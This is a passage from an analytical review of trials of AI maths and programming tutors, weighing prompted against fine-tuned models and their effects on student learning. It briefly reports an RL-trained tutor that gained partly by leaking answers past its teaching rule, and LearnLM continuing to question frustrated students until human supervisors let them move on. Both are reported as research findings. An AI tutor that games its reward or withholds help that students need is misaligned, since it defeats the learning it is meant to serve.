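Leaks can't account for most of the gains of the RL tutor with λ at 1.5. The judge found leaks in 5.4% of its dialogues, so at least 15.8 of its 21.2 points came from dialogues with no detected leak. This tutor had the same kind of student and problems and the same turn limit as LearnLM, so the test allowed much more progress than LearnLM's students made, even with few leaks. However, the RL tutor had been trained with this student on similar problems.

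The last two rows of the table suggest another cause. When the researchers removed the reward for solving the problem and rewarded only a judge's approval of the teaching, the gain fell from 12.6 to 7.6 points. LearnLM's raters likewise judged whether replies followed the teaching instructions, not whether the student could solve the problem afterwards. Such training doesn't directly reward a tutor for finding the hint that helps a stuck student continue.

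LearnLM probably withheld too much from this student, and both the strict prompt and the goal of its training are likely causes. The study can't show how much the training contributed, because it didn't test the Gemini models that Google built the two versions from. If those models had equally low gains with the same prompt, the training would not be the cause.

Changing the prompt would test Google's approach more fairly. A teacher could add "if the student fails twice, give the next step and let them finish". A model that follows teaching instructions well should then help more without stating the final answer. If the gain stayed at 4 points, the cause would be the model's judgement or habits that the prompt can't change. In the classroom trial that Google ran with Eedi, LearnLM had a much more detailed prompt and taught real students.

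## Trials with real students

Trials with real students suggest that a well-designed prompt can prevent the harm an unrestricted chatbot does to learning. Gains over ordinary practice without AI have mostly been small. None of the trials described here randomly assigned students to either a prompted or a fine-tuned version of the same model, so they provide little evidence about which method leads to more learning.

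A disappointing result can have several causes. Suppose a school tells its AI tutor never to state the answer, and its students learn no more than before. The tutor may have stated answers anyway or withheld them from students who needed an explanation, or the students may have ignored it. Fine-tuning might stop the tutor from stating answers, but a norm that doesn't suit the students needs rewriting, and students who ignore the tutor gain nothing from either prompting or fine-tuning.

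### GPT-4 with and without a guard on the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two GPT-4 tutors, GPT Base and GPT Tutor, with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the students practised, and they then took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with GPT Base, GPT Tutor, or only their books and notes.

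An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes both prompts. The GPT Base prompt contained the problem, an instruction for GPT-4 to help the student through it, and the sentence "Please follow the student's instructions carefully." The GPT Tutor prompt instructed GPT-4 to ask for the student's work before helping, to start with as little information as possible, and never to give the full solution. It also contained the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, with advice from teachers on how to respond to each.

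The table gives the average score with books and notes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the estimated difference each tutor made.

| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| Difference with GPT Base | +0.137 | −0.054 |
| Difference with GPT Tutor | +0.361 | −0.004 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 standard deviations (SD). GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged. The 95% interval for its effect on exam scores runs from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.02, which rules out all but a small benefit.

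The two prompts differed in content as well as in their norms. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time, whereas GPT Tutor had the solutions in its prompt. GPT Base's students might therefore have done worse because they had learned incorrect maths. To test this, Bastani and colleagues estimated how GPT Base's error rate on each practice problem affected scores on the matching exam problem. Their estimates give

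effect on exam = −0.035 − 0.029 × (rate of logical errors) − 0.099 × (rate of arithmetic errors).

At the average error rates of 42% and 8%, this comes to −0.055, very close to the measured loss. If GPT Base had made no errors, the loss would still have been 0.035, about two thirds as large. That fits the researchers' view that students did worse mainly because they used GPT Base as a "crutch". But the 0.035 has a standard error of 0.027, so the errors could account for much more of the loss than this calculation suggests.

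GPT Tutor's students more than doubled their practice scores without doing better on the exam, which suggests that they got a lot of help. The prompt banned full solutions but allowed hints to include the next step, and it required GPT-4 to tell students whether their answers were correct. A student could have worked through a whole problem by asking for one step after another, so GPT Tutor could have done much of the students' thinking without breaking the ban on full solutions.

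The students misjudged the effects. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam. A school that relied on student surveys would have missed both the harm from GPT Base and the lack of benefit from GPT Tutor.

### Questions, explanations and worked solutions

Keeping students from copying answers doesn't establish that questions teach better than explanations. *Turning Errors into Successes* compared the two in November 2026, using Gemini 3.5 Flash for both. The participants were 400 adults in the United States who had failed to write an equation for a fence with one side missing. They practised on three similar problems, such as a fence with a gate, and received one of four kinds of feedback after each attempt:

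- the correct equation alone
- the equation with a general explanation
- the same, plus a personalised explanation of any error
- a conversation with a Socratic tutor, which withheld the answer for up to six replies

The tutor led participants to the correct equation after 131 of their 206 errors, or 64%. On harder versions of the practice problems, the tutor group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) higher than the two groups that had received explanations (p = 0.048). The tutor group had no detectable advantage on the original type of problem or on one that combined several skills. Personalised explanations did no better than general ones, and neither kind was reliably better than showing the correct equation alone.

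This is modest evidence for asking questions, because only one of the three measures improved and the result was barely significant. The tutored group also practised for an average of 13.3 minutes, compared with about 7 for the others, who might have gained as much from six more minutes of problems. Despite the extra time, the tutored group found the session less frustrating and more interesting than the groups that read explanations did.

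Students can also learn from worked solutions. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), Pardos and Bhandari gave some of their 274 participants worked solutions to maths problems written by ChatGPT. These participants' scores rose by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. Solutions written by human tutors produced smaller gains, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The study didn't include a tutor that withheld answers, so it can't show whether one would have done better.

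A prompted physics tutor at Harvard had a less strict norm than GPT Tutor. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared it with a class in which students first worked on problems together and then received feedback from the lecturer. The trial took place in autumn 2023 with 194 students in a crossover design, so each student experienced both kinds of teaching (Shimabukuro, 2025). Students learned more with the tutor, as the title of the published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), indicates.

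KQED reports that the tutor had instructions to encourage students to think and try for themselves before it revealed the answer. It could therefore give the answer eventually, whereas GPT Tutor was not allowed to give full solutions at all. Kestin also gave the tutor the feedback notes he planned to use in class, and students in both conditions worked on the same activities. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes the tutor's prompts as rich in content and vetted in advance.

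The result shows that a carefully prompted model from 2023 could teach a lesson well, but it doesn't show which part of the prompt was responsible, because the trial compared the tutor with a class rather than with the same model given a plainer prompt. A tutor also lets each student set the pace, which a lecturer can't do for a whole room. The trial differed from the one in Turkey in its students, subject and comparison group, so the better result isn't evidence that a conditional rule works better than a hard limit.

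*GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan, 2025) also reports benefits from GPT-4 in schools. As with the physics tutor, the finding applies to the whole teaching arrangement, not just the prompt.

### Two prompted tutors in a programming course

*Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of prompting GPT-5 to tutor students in a Swiss master's course on mobile robotics. The Socratic tutor asked open questions and gave no direct solutions. The prompt-refinement tutor first checked whether the student's request was clear and showed an intention to learn. If not, it suggested two better versions, and it answered once the student sent an acceptable request. Both tutors could search the course materials.

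The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of two tutors for three lab sessions over six weeks and tested them before and after each session. They analysed the 66 students who attended the third session. In the first session, the Socratic group did 0.8 SD worse on the programming tasks than the other group. Learning did not differ significantly between the groups in the first two sessions, but in the third, the Socratic group's test score improved by 0.72 SD more than the other group's (95% interval 0.14 to 1.30).

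Most of that improvement made up for a lower starting point. The Socratic group had scored 0.52 SD lower on the third session's pre-test, so it finished only 0.20 SD ahead. If its low pre-test score was partly bad luck, some of the improvement would have happened anyway. The pre-test and post-test also used different kinds of questions. Brender and colleagues suggest that students needed time to get used to the Socratic tutor. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

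Afterwards, 52 of the students used a version of the chatbot without either set of teaching rules for a three-week project. Of the 29 who had used the Socratic tutor, 13 (45%) mostly asked for help with understanding, compared with 4 of the 23 (17%) who had used the other tutor. A teaching norm may therefore influence how students use AI even after the prompt is removed. However, students chose whether to take part in the project study, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

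Students can also get around a norm that the software enforces. In the third session with the prompt-refinement tutor, they copied 17 of 35 suggested requests unchanged, which satisfied the tutor's rule but skipped the thinking it was meant to encourage. Even so, they rated this tutor as better for learning than the Socratic group rated theirs. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, however, participants preferred the Socratic tutor, so students don't always resist questions. That tutor revealed the answer after six replies, which may have helped.

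### Getting students to use the tutor

In one trial, students often didn't talk to their AI tutor, which limited what it could teach them. *Turning Errors into Successes* describes this two-year trial by Oreopoulos and Low (2026) of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in daily remedial maths sessions at 18 middle schools. Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days. Students used it in 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

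Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, about what Khan Academy's exercises achieve without generative AI. Students used Khanmigo so little that the trial is weak evidence about whether its norms were good. If a tutor raised scores by 0.4 SD for students who used it properly, and only one in five did, the average gain would be 0.08 SD. Making the model follow its prompt more reliably would not help the students who didn't use it properly.

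*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether students learn more from a tutor when they have a stronger reason to use it. In March 2026, more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee spent one maths class on a practice platform called NUMI. The researchers randomly gave some of them an AI tutor designed not to state answers. After a mistake, the tutor guided the student through the problem, while students without it saw a worked solution instead.

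The researchers also randomly assigned students to a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before they could move on. The rule was meant to make copying less useful, because a student who didn't understand one answer would probably fail the next question. Among students without AI, the rule increased the share who got three in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but their scores on a test a week later didn't improve.

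Adding the AI tutor to the mastery rule raised the share of students who correctly answered the first exercise's test question by about 3 percentage points. For comparison, the practice itself raised it by about 4 points for students with neither AI nor the mastery rule. But the tutor's effect was only marginally significant, and it almost disappeared without the mastery rule. It was also one of several outcomes, so the evidence that the two work well together is promising but not firm.

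The platform's records suggest how the tutor might have helped. Students with AI completed fewer questions, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next question right. They also took longer to reach that correct answer. The tutor would have looked harmful if the trial had counted only completed exercises. Counting only runs of three correct answers would have made the mastery rule look like a success.

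Students in the Turkish trial sent GPT Tutor more messages than GPT Base, and the number grew over the four sessions. They also spent 13% more time with it. This is evidence against the suggestion by Oreopoulos and colleagues that students may have lost interest once they realised GPT Tutor wouldn't give them the answers. More use evidently doesn't guarantee more learning if students can get each step from the tutor.

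Learning was also hard to measure in the trial by Chang and colleagues, in which software chose among 20 tutoring prompts. The trial ran in March and April 2026 on a Dutch tutoring platform, where students often left without doing any exercises. More students moved on to an exercise when the software sometimes tried other prompts, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Students who did exercises got 76% right after conversations that a model judge had scored above their own average, and 70% after the others, but this gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.281).

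The judge gave higher scores to conversations that led to an exercise (0.599, compared with 0.560). This is weak support for using its scores to measure teaching, because they also reflected the student's understanding and curiosity. A keen student could have raised the score and gone on to the exercise whatever the tutor did.

All 20 prompts prohibited the tutor from giving away the answer, so the trial mainly compared teaching styles. In simulation, the software had favoured asking students to explain the topic to the tutor. With real students, it switched to a supportive coach that guided them step by step.

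### A trained model with a human supervisor

Google and Eedi's classroom trial is the only one described here that used a language model fine-tuned for teaching. According to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 165 students at five UK secondary schools took part in May and June 2025. When students got the first question of a unit wrong, 91 of them received a prewritten hint about their mistake, and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. The software randomly assigned each chat to either a human working alone or LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a human checking every message LearnLM wrote.

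The table gives the percentage of students who succeeded after each kind of help, adjusted for their earlier performance.

| | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the original answer | 65.4 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| Answered any later question in the unit correctly | 86.8 | 94.9 | 95.4 |
| Answered the first question of the next unit correctly | 56.2 | 60.7 | 66.2 |

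The first row is the weakest evidence of learning because students retried the question they had just discussed. On the next unit, students did 5.5 percentage points better after LearnLM than after a human tutor. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, and the researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. LearnLM's advantage over prewritten hints was 10 points and much more certain.

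These results can't be attributed to LearnLM's training alone, because the model also had Eedi's detailed prompt and human supervisors. The trial didn't include ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash with the same prompt and supervisors, which could have done just as well or much worse.

Because supervisors intervened, the trial also did not test how LearnLM would have applied its norms alone. The supervisors often let a student move on when LearnLM would have kept asking questions, because they judged that its norm of probing for understanding no longer suited the student. All five supervisors whom the researchers interviewed mentioned the problem of continued questioning, and one said that students "just got frustrated" and lost interest in the question.

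Supervising the model may also have improved the tutors' own teaching. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) gave tutors AI suggestions during their sessions. The tutors' students became more likely to master maths topics, by 9 percentage points for students of the lower-rated tutors. A tutor can therefore teach better with a model's help, even if the model couldn't teach by itself. In the Eedi trial, the same tutors worked in both kinds of session, and some said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM. If they used these when working alone, the trial would have underestimated the benefit of LearnLM's suggestions.

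### What a direct comparison would require

Nearly all the evidence about student learning comes from prompted models. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) notes that the most advanced tools studied so far were ChatGPT or similar systems, mostly with prompt engineering. Of the 88 studies in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, 15 trained some part of the tutoring system and 34 measured an outcome for the learner or the task. The evidence for fine-tuning a tutor still comes mainly from leakage rates, simulated students and expert ratings.

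In one school trial described in that review, Chung and colleagues (2026) paired a language-model tutor with a component trained by reinforcement learning to choose practice problems of suitable difficulty. After five months, high-school students given the adaptive sequence did better on an unassisted final exam than those given a fixed one. Training helped these students by changing which problems they worked on, so the result doesn't show that training a tutor to phrase its replies differently would help.

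Better models may not automatically produce more learning either. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis of studies in universities, found no significant difference in learning between model versions. The paper suggests that the tasks in those studies rarely required abilities the earlier models lacked. The versions it discusses, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, are now old. Finding no significant difference is also weak evidence that there is none, especially when the studies differ in many other ways.

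A direct comparison would give the original and fine-tuned versions of one model the same detailed prompt and randomly assign students to them. It would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

students. A difference of 0.24 SD, the size of the Socratic tutor's advantage over explanations, would require about 270 students per group. A difference of 0.1 SD would require almost 1,600. Good pre-test data would reduce these numbers, and assigning whole classes would increase them. The Eedi trial had 74 students in its tutoring group, so even with an ordinary Gemini tutor for comparison, it could have detected only a large effect of training.

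Such a trial would also need to record how often each tutor broke its norms and how much students used it, and later test the students without help. If the fine-tuned tutor leaked fewer answers but its students learned no more, the leaks may have mattered little or the tutor may have withheld help that students needed. A third group, using the original model with a revised prompt, could show whether changing the norm helped more than enforcing it better.
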